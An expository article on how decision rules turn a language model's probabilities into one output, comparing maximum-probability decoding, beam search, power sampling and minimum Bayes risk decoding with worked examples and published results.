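# Bayesian decision rules and maximum-probability decoding for choosing a language model's output

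## How a rule turns a model's probabilities into one answer

A language model assigns a probability to every text that might follow a given prompt. A person who asks it a question wants one answer, but the probabilities alone do not determine which answer to return. Choosing one requires a decision rule, a procedure that turns a probability distribution over outputs into a single output. People who work on text generation call this step decoding.

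Maximum-probability decoding, also called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, returns the complete output to which the model gives the highest probability. For each output the system could return, a Bayesian decision rule computes a loss, which measures how bad that output would be if another output were the right one. It averages this loss over every output that might be right and returns the output with the lowest average. The two procedures often return the same output. When they differ, the cause may be the loss function or an earlier choice about whether an output means the full text or only the final answer.

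### The probability of a whole text

Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a complete text, as Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, set it out, is the product of these token probabilities and the probability of an end marker after the last token. For a prompt x and a text y of n tokens:

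p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | x, y)

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the first token of a reply, and gives 0.9 to ending the reply there. The one-word reply has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The other 0.46 is spread over every other reply, including "Paris, France" and "It is Paris", which count as separate outcomes even though a reader would take them as the same answer.

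Nobody can list every possible text, so finding the most probable one, called the mode, requires a search. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial texts at each step and keeps the most probable results. Both methods only approximate the mode.

Training gives a model its probabilities but doesn't choose an answer from them. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the texts in the training data become more probable. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that the usual training objective, cross-entropy, is at its minimum when the model's distribution equals the true distribution of outputs given inputs. So even a perfectly trained model would only reproduce how often each answer follows a given question. If 40% of the people who write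 a certain review give five stars and 30% give one star, a perfect model assigns those ratings probabilities of 40% and 30%, and somebody still has to decide which rating to print.

### How the loss fixes the choice

Statistical decision theory supplies the vocabulary. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, lists its ingredients: a set of outcomes that might occur, a probability distribution over them, a set of actions open to the decision maker, and a loss function L(a, o), which gives the cost of taking action a when outcome o occurs. In decoding, the action is the output that the system returns, and the outcome is the output that would have been right. The expected loss of a, also called its Bayes risk, is

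R(a) = Σ p(o | x) × L(a, o), summed over all outcomes o.

A Bayes rule selects the action with the smallest expected loss, R(a). Many papers on language models use a utility, a number for how good an output is, instead of a loss. Reversing the sign turns one into the other, so maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected loss select the same output.

The choice of output depends on the loss function. Under 0-1 loss, for example, the right output has a loss of 0 and every other output has a loss of 1. The expected loss of choosing output a is then 1 − p(a | x), which is smallest when a is the most probable output. Maximum-probability decoding is therefore the Bayes rule for 0-1 loss, which penalizes a near miss as much as nonsense.

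Absolute error, |a − o|, applies when the outputs are numbers. Its expected value is lowest when the chosen number, a, is the median of the model's distribution. Moving a slightly upwards increases the error for every outcome o below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every outcome above it, so the move lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above a.

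Squared error, (a − o)², leads to the mean. *REAL* is a paper on training language models to give scores, and *REAL* (2026) contains a short proof. Write μ for the mean of the distribution, and add and subtract μ inside the square. The cross-term averages to zero, which leaves

R(a) = (a − μ)² + variance.

The variance does not depend on a, so the best a system can do is to set a = μ.

Lukasik and colleagues give the example of a model predicting the star rating of a product review. The model gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. The mode is five. The median is three, which has an expected absolute error of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for five. The mean is 3.2, which no reviewer can give. Each of these is the best prediction under a different measure of error.

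Gneiting argues that a request for a forecast means little until the person asking names either the loss or the quantity wanted, such as the mean. He simulates an asset price that varies widely from day to day. A "statistician" who knows how the prices arise forecasts the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has a much lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The distribution is so skewed that its median is less than half its mean, and the median is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. A forecaster who knows in advance that absolute error will be used, and so reports the median, gets 0.86.

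With real language models, the effect is in the same direction but smaller. Lukasik and colleagues predicted Amazon star ratings by drawing 16 samples per question from Google's PaLM 2 models and taking the median. For the smallest model, the average absolute error fell from 0.495 with greedy decoding to 0.474. For the largest, it fell only from 0.294 to 0.291. They observe that larger models sometimes spread their probability less widely, and when one answer has nearly all the probability, the mode, median and mean are close together. Even the right rule cannot correct bad probabilities. *TRACT* (2025), another paper on models that give scores, reports that a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy can still make large numerical errors when the system returns the mean.

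### One problem, five reasoning paths

Language models often write out their working before they answer, which adds a further complication. Suppose a model has only five possible responses to an arithmetic problem, each a different line of reasoning that ends in a number.

| Reasoning path | Probability | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 12 |
| B | 0.25 | 15 |
| C | 0.20 | 15 |
| D | 0.10 | 15 |
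| E | 0.15 | 14 |

Maximum-probability decoding over full texts returns path A, so the user reads 12. But the user asked for a number, and the path is only a latent variable, meaning something that affects which output is right or likely but that nobody observes in advance. Marginalising over a latent variable means adding up probability over all its values. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) does this by defining the probability of an answer as the total probability of all the texts that express it. The answer 15 then has probability 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55, compared with 0.30 for 12 and 0.15 for 14. So 15 is the most likely answer, although each path that leads to it is less likely than path A.

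Both 12 and 15 are modes, one of the distribution over texts and the other of the distribution over answers. The expected losses over answers are as follows.

| Answer returned | 0-1 loss | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.70 | 1.95 | 5.55 |
| 13.95 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.7475 |
| 14 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| 15 | **0.45** | **1.05** | 2.85 |

The mean has the lowest expected squared error, but no path reaches it: 0.30 × 12 + 0.55 × 15 + 0.15 × 14 = 13.95. This answer is certain to be wrong for the number of eggs in a basket, so squared error is a poor choice of loss for that problem, but it may be a good answer for the number of minutes until a delivery arrives. If the system may only return an answer that some path reaches, minimizing expected squared error selects 14, the least probable of the three.

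Eikema and colleagues illustrate the same situation with a two-peaked curve. Under squared error, the best point lies between the peaks, where the model assigns little probability. They regard this as a warning about some utilities for text, since a compromise between two good replies can be worse than either.

Tomov and colleagues convert each sampled text into a structured answer, such as a set of items, and then build the best answer out of the parts. If the loss counts every item wrongly included or left out, the best set contains exactly the items with a probability of at least one half. On questions with several correct answers, and with Google's Gemma 3 4B model, sets built this way had an average loss of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the lowest-risk sampled answer and 0.89 for beam search. The best set can also be empty. For example, a model asked which oceans border the United States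 might reply "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian" in three separate samples, so that no ocean reaches one half and the best set under this loss contains nothing. An empty reply can be a sensible abstention or useless, depending on what the user needed, and the loss has to reflect that.

### Where the two rules came from

Statisticians developed the general theory long before language models existed. Abraham Wald helped found it, and two of its textbooks are Morris DeGroot's *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970) and James Berger's *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* (second edition, 1985).

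The maximum-probability rule came to language technology from communications engineering. Lafferty and Suhm, in *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models*, describe the "noisy channel" picture behind it. A source emits a message X with probability P(X), and a channel distorts it into an observation Y with probability P(Y | X). The decoder returns the message with the highest P(X | Y), which is also the message with the highest P(Y | X) × P(X). In speech recognition, X is the sentence and Y is the sound. P(X) is the language model, which was then one component of a larger system. For this use, Lafferty and Suhm cite Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer on speech (1983) and Brown and colleagues on translation (1990).

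In coding theory, the study of sending data over unreliable lines, the best decoding rule depends on the choice of loss. The permitted messages are strings of bits called codewords. *Modern Coding Theory* (Montanari and Urbanke, 2007) gives two rules. Returning the most likely codeword minimises the chance of getting any part of it wrong, while returning the most likely value of each bit separately minimises the expected share of wrong bits. The two rules can give different answers. If the possible codewords are 011, 101 and 110, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first rule returns 011. Each bit is more likely to be 1 than 0, so the second rule returns 111, which is not a codeword.

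Speech recognition had the same mismatch, because engineers built recognisers to find the most probable sentence but judged them by the number of wrong words. *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, by Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, gives an example in which the speaker said "I'm doing fine". The most probable sentence was "I do inside", at 0.16, which got every word wrong. "By doing fine" had a probability of only 0.11 but got just one word wrong. Its words also appeared in many other likely sentences, so it had the highest expected number of correct words, 1.22 against 0.79 for "I do inside".

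Decoders that minimise expected loss appeared in several places within a few years. In *Parsing Algorithms and Metrics* (1996), Goodman built a parser that maximises the expected number of correct parts in a sentence's tree, and showed that the best tree by that standard can have zero probability under the model. He still thought that getting the whole tree exactly right was sometimes the right target. If a flight-booking system attaches "on Tuesday" to the wrong word in "find me all flights on Tuesday", it may wait until Tuesday to search, so one error ruins the result. But an editor correcting a draft translation benefits from each part that is right.

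In speech recognition, Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997) minimised expected word error over a list of likely sentences in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*. Goel, Byrne and Khudanpur (1998) then stated the problem for a general loss function in *LVCSR rescoring with modified loss functions*. Goel and Byrne (2000) used the name "minimum Bayes risk" in their title, *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*, and also applied the approach to tagging names in transcribed speech.

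In 2004 Kumar and Byrne extended minimum Bayes-risk decoding to translation in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*. They took 1,000 candidate translations of each Chinese sentence and returned the one closest on average to the others, weighted by probability. They called the 0-1 loss behind maximum-probability decoding "very harsh" because it gives good and poor translations the same penalty. The gains were modest. Decoding for BLEU, a score based on matching word sequences, raised BLEU from 31.2 to 31.5, and decoding for word error cut word error from 64.9% to 64.3%. Improving one measure could also worsen another, as when a loss based on grammatical structure lowered BLEU to 30.7.

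Different rules can choose the same output. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney report in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors* that in speech recognition, the decisions often stay the same when word error replaces sentence error as the loss.

Researchers have defended four ways of choosing an output from today's language models. The first is to return the most probable output. Its defenders hold that the remaining difficulty is finding that output or improving the model's probabilities. The second, minimum Bayes risk decoding, is to return the output with the highest expected utility, which its advocates usually estimate by comparing sampled outputs with each other. The third is to add up the probability of the reasoning paths that lead to each final answer and then choose among the answers, as self-consistency does by a majority vote among samples. The fourth, and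 most thoroughly Bayesian, is to average over everything else that is unknown as well, including the user's intent, the strategy for solving the problem and the model's weights.

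## The case for the most probable output

Some tasks have one right output, and every other output is a failure. A system that reads a phone number off a scanned form gets no credit for nine right digits out of ten. Under this 0-1 loss, no rule does better on average than returning the most probable output, provided the model's probabilities are right.

Maximum-probability decoding also needs only the probabilities that the model already computes. To minimise any other expected loss, somebody has to choose the loss, and they may choose a poor one. For example, Kumar and Byrne's translations scored lower on BLEU when they decoded for a loss based on grammar. The usual ways of approximating the most probable output take little computation and return the same text every time.

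Choosing the most probable output can filter out errors in the training data. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. Stories sampled from a model that learned this collection perfectly would average ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. But at every word the correct spelling is more probable than a mistake, so the most probable story has no errors.

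### Greedy decoding and beam search

A toy model has a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and generates texts exactly two tokens long. It gives "ab" a probability of 0.40, "ba" 0.30, "bb" 0.30 and "aa" 0, so the mode is "ab".

Greedy decoding repeatedly appends the most probable next token until it appends the end marker. In the toy model, b has a probability of 0.60 as the first token, because two texts begin with it, and a has 0.40. Greedy decoding picks b and can then produce only "ba" or "bb", which have a probability of 0.30 each. It misses the mode because it chooses the first token without comparing the probabilities of the complete texts.

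Beam search delays committing to one text by keeping n partial texts, where n is the beam size. It starts from an empty text. In each round, it extends every unfinished text with every possible token, multiplies the text's probability by the new token's probability, and keeps the n most probable results. Finished texts stay in the comparison but are not extended. The search stops when the most probable text in the beam is finished. With a beam size of two, the system keeps both "a" and "b" after the first round, compares "ab", "ba" and "bb" after the second, and returns "ab". Beam search requires roughly n runs of the model per token, and with a beam size of one it is the same as greedy decoding.

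A wider beam makes this mistake rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose there are three possible first tokens, with probabilities 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The first two each lead to two equally likely texts, while the third leads to only one. That one text is the mode, with a probability of 0.30, and the next most probable text has a probability of 0.18. A beam of two drops the third token at the first step and so misses the mode. A beam of three would find it, but real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens, and nobody knows in advance how wide the beam has to be.

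### The true modes of translation models

Until 2019, researchers could not say how often beam search missed the mode in neural machine translation, because nobody had computed the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found it with an exact search. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so once the search has a complete translation with a probability of 0.01, it can discard any partial translation whose probability is below 0.01, along with all its continuations. The search takes its first threshold from the beam search result, explores the remaining branches one at a time, and raises the threshold whenever it finds a more probable translation. When no branches remain, the best translation found is the mode.

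They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences that a standard model was to translate into German.

| Search method | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

In the main experiment, the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, including almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. For three models with other designs, it was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences.

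An empty text can be the most probable output because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A good translation of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.0012. An empty translation consists of only the end marker, so if a model gives that marker a probability of 0.002 at the first position, the empty translation is more probable than the good one.

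Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, and concluded that translation systems of this kind needed "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work. They also tested some repairs on the part of the test set where the slower searches finished. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence ruled out empty ones, but many of the most probable translations were still much too short. Dividing the log-probability by the length brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU, below the 37.0 of plain beam search. The best score, 37.9, came from choosing the most probable text of the same length as the human translation. This method requires having the human translation already, but the result shows that the model's probabilities were a good guide among texts of the right length.

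These findings undercut the usual argument for beam search, which is that it approximates the mode with little computation. Translations got worse as the approximation got closer, so the success of beam search must be partly due to something else. *Maximum Aposteriori vs. Minimum Bayes Risk decoding*, a post on the blog Machine Translation Weekly, describes one hypothesis, that beam search favours texts that spread their information evenly over the words, as people tend to do.

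### How little probability the mode holds

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the decision rule instead. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. For each input, they sampled 1,000 translations according to the model's probabilities and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations.

On sentences held out from the training data, the 1,000 samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On the test sets they covered between 6.9% and 9.1% for German, and less than 1% for Sinhala and Nepali. For 87% of the test sentences from Nepali into English, all 1,000 samples were different. On the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, the beam search output appeared among the samples for fewer than one sentence in ten.

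Empty translations were rare too. They appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test inputs, and for those inputs, about 1 in 1,000 samples was empty. A model's mode can therefore be a translation that it almost never produces. Eikema and Aziz also found that random samples matched the lengths and word frequencies of human translations better than beam search did. They concluded that the models had learned translation reasonably well and that the mode was "essentially arbitrary".

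Under 0-1 loss, the mode is the best choice even when its probability is low. If the mode has a probability of 0.1% and every other translation has less, the mode is still the most likely to match the right answer exactly. But every choice then fails at least 99.9% of the time, so their expected losses are almost identical. Any measure that gives partial credit will separate the candidates far better. Eikema and Aziz point out that nobody judges translations by exact match.

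Favouring probable translations worked much better than choosing one at random, even though the most probable translation was often useless. On the test sets, beam search scored 28.6 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to a human translation, while a single random sample scored 22.4 on average.

### Conditioning away the bad modes

The reply from Yoshida and colleagues begins by showing that even a perfect model can have a terrible mode. Suppose an input has K good outputs, all equally likely, but a small share ε of the training examples contains one of ten bad outputs instead, also equally likely. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/K and each bad one ε/10. The mode is good only if

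ε < 10 / (K + 10).

A short sentence with 20 good translations has a good mode as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. A scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, so its mode is good only if fewer than about 8 in 10³⁰ examples are bad. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model has a bad mode, even though sampling from it would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

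The argument depends on how many good outputs there are, and the measurements fit it. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches on larger models, including LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. Its mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. When its mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA further trained on instructions and replies, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7% of the prompts, mostly the open-ended ones. In translation, the probability of an empty output fell as the source sentence got longer, but the empty mode became more common because the number of good translations grew even faster, leaving each with a smaller share of the probability.

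Their remedy is to search for the most probable output among those with some desired property, such as a given length. For a Chinese headline reporting that a bomb in a Thai tourist area killed four people, the translation model's most probable output was empty. It was about five times as probable as the most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." When the length was fixed and allowed a full sentence, the model's most probable output was nearly always fluent and relevant. The exact search was so slow that they stopped at 12 tokens.

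For longer texts they used beam search with a helper model, called a classifier, that estimates whether a partial text will end up with the desired property. Bayes' rule gives the score for each partial text:

log p(partial text) + log p(property | partial text).

On 248 prompts for LLaMA-7B, human raters preferred the results 55.0% of the time and those of ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time.

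This defends a modified rule that loses some of the original's simplicity, because someone must now specify which outputs are unacceptable. In the translation tests, Yoshida and colleagues took the target length from the human translation, which a working system would not have. In the LLaMA test, the required property was a high score from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate replies. That filter removes dull or unhelpful replies as well as broken ones, so it works much like a utility function. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the LLaMA result suggestive.

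For tasks with few good outputs, choosing the most probable output works well without modification. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammar correction, using the same model design for both. When several people answered the same input, their corrections differed much less than their translations. The grammar model gave its most probable correction, the mode, an average probability of 40%. For grammar correction, beam search found the mode for every sentence once the beam size exceeded 10, and quality levelled off instead of falling. In translation, even a beam size of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair, and BLEU peaked at a beam size of four before dropping sharply.

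### The power distribution

Work on reasoning revived interest in likely outputs in 2025. Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that an automatic checker accepts. Several groups had found that this training mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions to which it already assigned high probability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether sampling from a sharpened version of the model's original distribution could give the same benefit without training.

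They used the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete text to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α, summed over all texts y′.

At α = 1, the power distribution is the model's own distribution. If one text is twice as probable as another under the model, it becomes 16 times as probable at α = 4. As α tends to infinity, all the probability moves to the mode, so increasing α from 1 shifts from ordinary sampling towards maximum-probability decoding.

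Lowering the temperature is a more familiar way to sharpen a model. At every step, it raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales, so a temperature of 1/4 means a power of four. The two methods can shift probability in opposite directions, as the earlier toy model shows.

| Text | Model | Power distribution, α = 4 | Temperature 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 61.2% | 16.5% |
| ba | 30% | 19.4% | 41.8% |
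| bb | 30% | 19.4% | 41.8% |

Under the power distribution, the weight for starting with a is 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, and the weight for starting with b is 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0162. Under a low temperature, the weight for b is (0.3 + 0.3)⁴ = 0.1296, because the system adds the probabilities of the continuations before raising the sum to the fourth power. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the mode less likely here than it was originally, and in the limit it gives greedy decoding. Karan and Du argue that the difference matters for reasoning, where an early step can look promising because it has many continuations, even if none of them is very probable.

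### Sampling by repeated revision

Sampling directly from the power distribution would require adding up p(y′ | x)^α over all possible texts, which is infeasible. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a general method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio between two probabilities. They use it to revise a draft many times.

1. The system writes a block of 192 tokens with the model at a temperature of 1/4.
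2. It picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before that position and rewrites the rest.
3. It replaces the old version with the new one with probability min(1, r), where r = [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)].
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, it adds another block and starts revising again, until the text is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

Here q is the probability that the low-temperature model would write the part in question. It corrects for the model proposing some texts more often than others. The sum over all texts cancels out of r, so the system never has to compute it.

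In the toy model, suppose the draft is "ba" and the system rewrites it from the first token as "ab". Then r = (0.4⁴ × 0.418) / (0.3⁴ × 0.165) = 8, and the system always accepts the change. It accepts the reverse change only one time in eight. Over many rounds, the frequency of each draft approaches its probability under the power distribution. But long texts can require an enormous number of rounds, and ten per block may be far too few.

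Karan and Du tested the sampler with α = 4 on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). They compared the results with those of the same models after training with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, on mathematics problems like those in MATH500. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer per problem.

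| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
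| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct** | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning with GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. The largest gap in the table, on programming with Phi-3.5, is a poor measure of the method's strength because GRPO had made that model worse.

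Low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement. On MATH500, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, and power sampling added another 5.8. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reran Karan and Du's sampler on the same three models and averaged eight runs. It beat low temperature by 3.8 to 5.1 points on mathematics and 2.5 to 4.0 on programming, but was slightly behind on the science questions. Power sampling also generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, although Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, have since made a similar sampler up to 12.6 times faster.

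### Favouring likely texts without always taking the mode

These results support favouring likely texts, but they don't show that a system should always return the mode. Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4 among the values they tried, and changed little above α = 2. If the mode were the best answer, accuracy would have kept rising with α.

The average hides large differences between problems. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 16 responses to each of 20 MATH500 problems at α = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One problem reached its highest accuracy only at α = 16, another was already at 100% at α = 2, and others did best in between. Compared with using the best value for each problem, using α = 4 for every problem lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and using α = 2 lowered it by 13.

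Xiao and colleagues also proved when more sharpening helps. Let P be the probability that a text drawn from the power distribution is correct. Let δ be the average log-probability of the correct texts minus that of the incorrect ones, where the model supplies the log-probabilities and the averages are over the power distribution. Then

dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ.

More sharpening raises accuracy as long as correct texts are more probable on average than incorrect ones, and lowers it otherwise. As α grows, δ approaches the gap between the most probable correct text and the most probable incorrect one. If the most probable text overall is incorrect, accuracy eventually falls towards zero, even if a little sharpening helped at first.

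In the arithmetic problem with five reasoning paths, sharpening is harmful if the right answer is 15. The probability that one sample reaches 15 falls from 0.55 at α = 1 to 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.39 at α = 4, while the probability of the wrong answer 12 rises from 0.30 to 0.57, because the most probable single path leads to 12. Sharpening can also harm a later vote among samples. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that a majority vote was less accurate with power samples than with ordinary ones in seven of nine tests.

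Since nobody knows in advance for which problems the most probable output is wrong, Xiao and colleagues adjust α for each problem while sampling. They raise it when the answers that most samples agree on also tend to come from the more probable texts, and lower it when those answers tend to come from the less probable ones. This method solved 81.4% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for a fixed α of four. The comparison favors the adaptive method because it takes a vote over up to 12 samples, while the fixed method uses only one.

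The samplers in these experiments also probably don't reach the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran Karan and Du's method for 400 steps. At higher values of α, it accepted changes almost entirely according to whether they made the text more probable, and then got stuck. They also found that a faster method, which develops 64 drafts in parallel and copies the promising ones, produced final drafts that descended from only six distinct beginnings. A much simpler procedure recovered most of the faster method's gains by writing several low-temperature drafts at once and, at regular intervals, keeping and copying only the most probable ones.

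Talwar and colleagues then trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do. If the distribution itself caused the gains, this model should have outperformed the samplers. But it improved on low-temperature sampling inconsistently, and only when the original model was already fairly good at the task.

How a system searches for likely texts still matters. Zhou and colleagues built a version of the sampler that restarts its revisions at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. They compared it with a baseline that generates several complete answers, using about the same number of tokens, and returns the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Their sampler did better in all six comparisons when the baseline used ordinary samples, and in five of six when it used low-temperature samples. Both their sampler and the simple procedure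 of Talwar and colleagues choose between drafts before the text is finished, when they can still undo a bad early step.

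## The case for the output with the highest expected utility

Maximum-probability decoding ranks each text by its own probability, while the ranking in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is also based on how closely the text resembles others that might be right. A translation close to many other plausible translations is a safe choice because it will still be fairly good if one of the others is right.

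Write u(h, y) for the utility of returning text h when y is the right text. For translation, the utility is usually an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one, called the reference. The ideal choice is the text h with the highest average utility over everything that a competent person might have written in response to the input x:

h* = the text h that maximises Σ P_human(y | x) × u(h, y), summed over all texts y.

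Nobody knows P_human, so in practice the model's own distribution p(y | x) is used instead. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, observe that few researchers have examined this substitution, which may fail if the model had little training data. But they also see an advantage in using the whole distribution, because it can represent the range of good answers well even when some of the model's outputs are poor.

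### An example with four texts

Suppose a model gives four possible translations of a message about a meeting. Text A means that the meeting is cancelled. Texts B, C and D are three ways of saying that it will take place later. The table gives the utility of choosing each text, depending on which text is right.

| Text returned | Probability | A is right | B is right | C is right | D is right | Expected utility |
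|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.57** |
| C | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.55 |

The expected utility of B is 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.57. MBR decoding returns B, although A is the most probable output. B, C and D have a total probability of 0.60, and each has most of the maximum utility when one of the other two is right.

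An exact-match utility, the counterpart of 0-1 loss, reverses the result. Each text's expected utility is then its probability, and A has the highest, at 0.40.

If the similarity between B, C and D were below about 0.49, A would have the highest expected utility instead of B. The same would be true if A's probability rose above about 0.47 and the other three probabilities fell in proportion.

### Candidates and pseudo-references

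Nobody can list every possible text, so with real models MBR decoding makes two approximations. It chooses from a limited set of candidates, and it estimates each candidate's expected utility from a sample of texts, called pseudo-references because they stand in for human references.

1. Draw N texts from the model as candidates.
2. Draw S texts from the model as pseudo-references, or use the candidates again.
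3. Compute the utility of every candidate against every pseudo-reference.
4. Average each candidate's utilities over the pseudo-references.
5. Return the candidate with the highest average.

This takes N × S comparisons, which is a lot of computation, though some algorithms need less. If the model draws each token according to its unaltered probabilities, a method called ancestral sampling, the average in step 4 is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected utility under the model. If the same text is drawn more than once, the average includes it each time.

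With a small sample, the system may not return the text with the highest expected utility. Suppose all four texts in the example are candidates and the system draws five pseudo-references, getting A three times and B and C once each. A then averages (3 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.64 and B averages (0.3 + 1 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.42, so the system returns A. This happens whenever A makes up at least three of the five draws, which has a probability of 32%. With 100 pseudo-references, the chance of returning A falls to about 9%. The system may also return C or D instead of B, but that lowers expected utility by only 0.01 or 0.02.

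More pseudo-references cannot make up for poor candidates. Tomov and colleagues point out that MBR decoding over texts can do no better than the lowest-risk text the model happened to generate.

Researchers often use the same samples as both candidates and pseudo-references, but Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that the approximations made with each are independent. They tested translation between English and each of German, Romanian and Nepali. When they used the same samples for both, translations kept improving as they increased the number of samples from 30 to 405. Translations were better still with up to 1,005 candidates and only 100 pseudo-references. A closer approximation to the highest expected utility thus improved translations, whereas a closer approximation to the mode with beam search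 had made them worse. This suggests that expected utility is a better target for translation.

The two roles also call for different kinds of samples, because the candidates need to include at least one excellent text, while the pseudo-references need to represent the range of texts that people would write. In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) compared sampling methods for each role separately, translating English to and from German and Russian. The best candidates came from epsilon sampling, which never picks a token with a probability below a fixed threshold, here 0.02. The best pseudo-references came from nucleus sampling, which at each step picks only from the most probable tokens that together make up a given share of the probability, here 90%.

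Eikema and Aziz recommended ancestral sampling for the pseudo-references, because any other method biases the estimate of expected utility under the model. But the goal is high utility under the human distribution. Nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens, may bring the samples closer to what people write, even as it moves them away from the model's distribution. The differences were small. From German into English, nucleus sampling scored 86.0 and ancestral sampling 85.8 on COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

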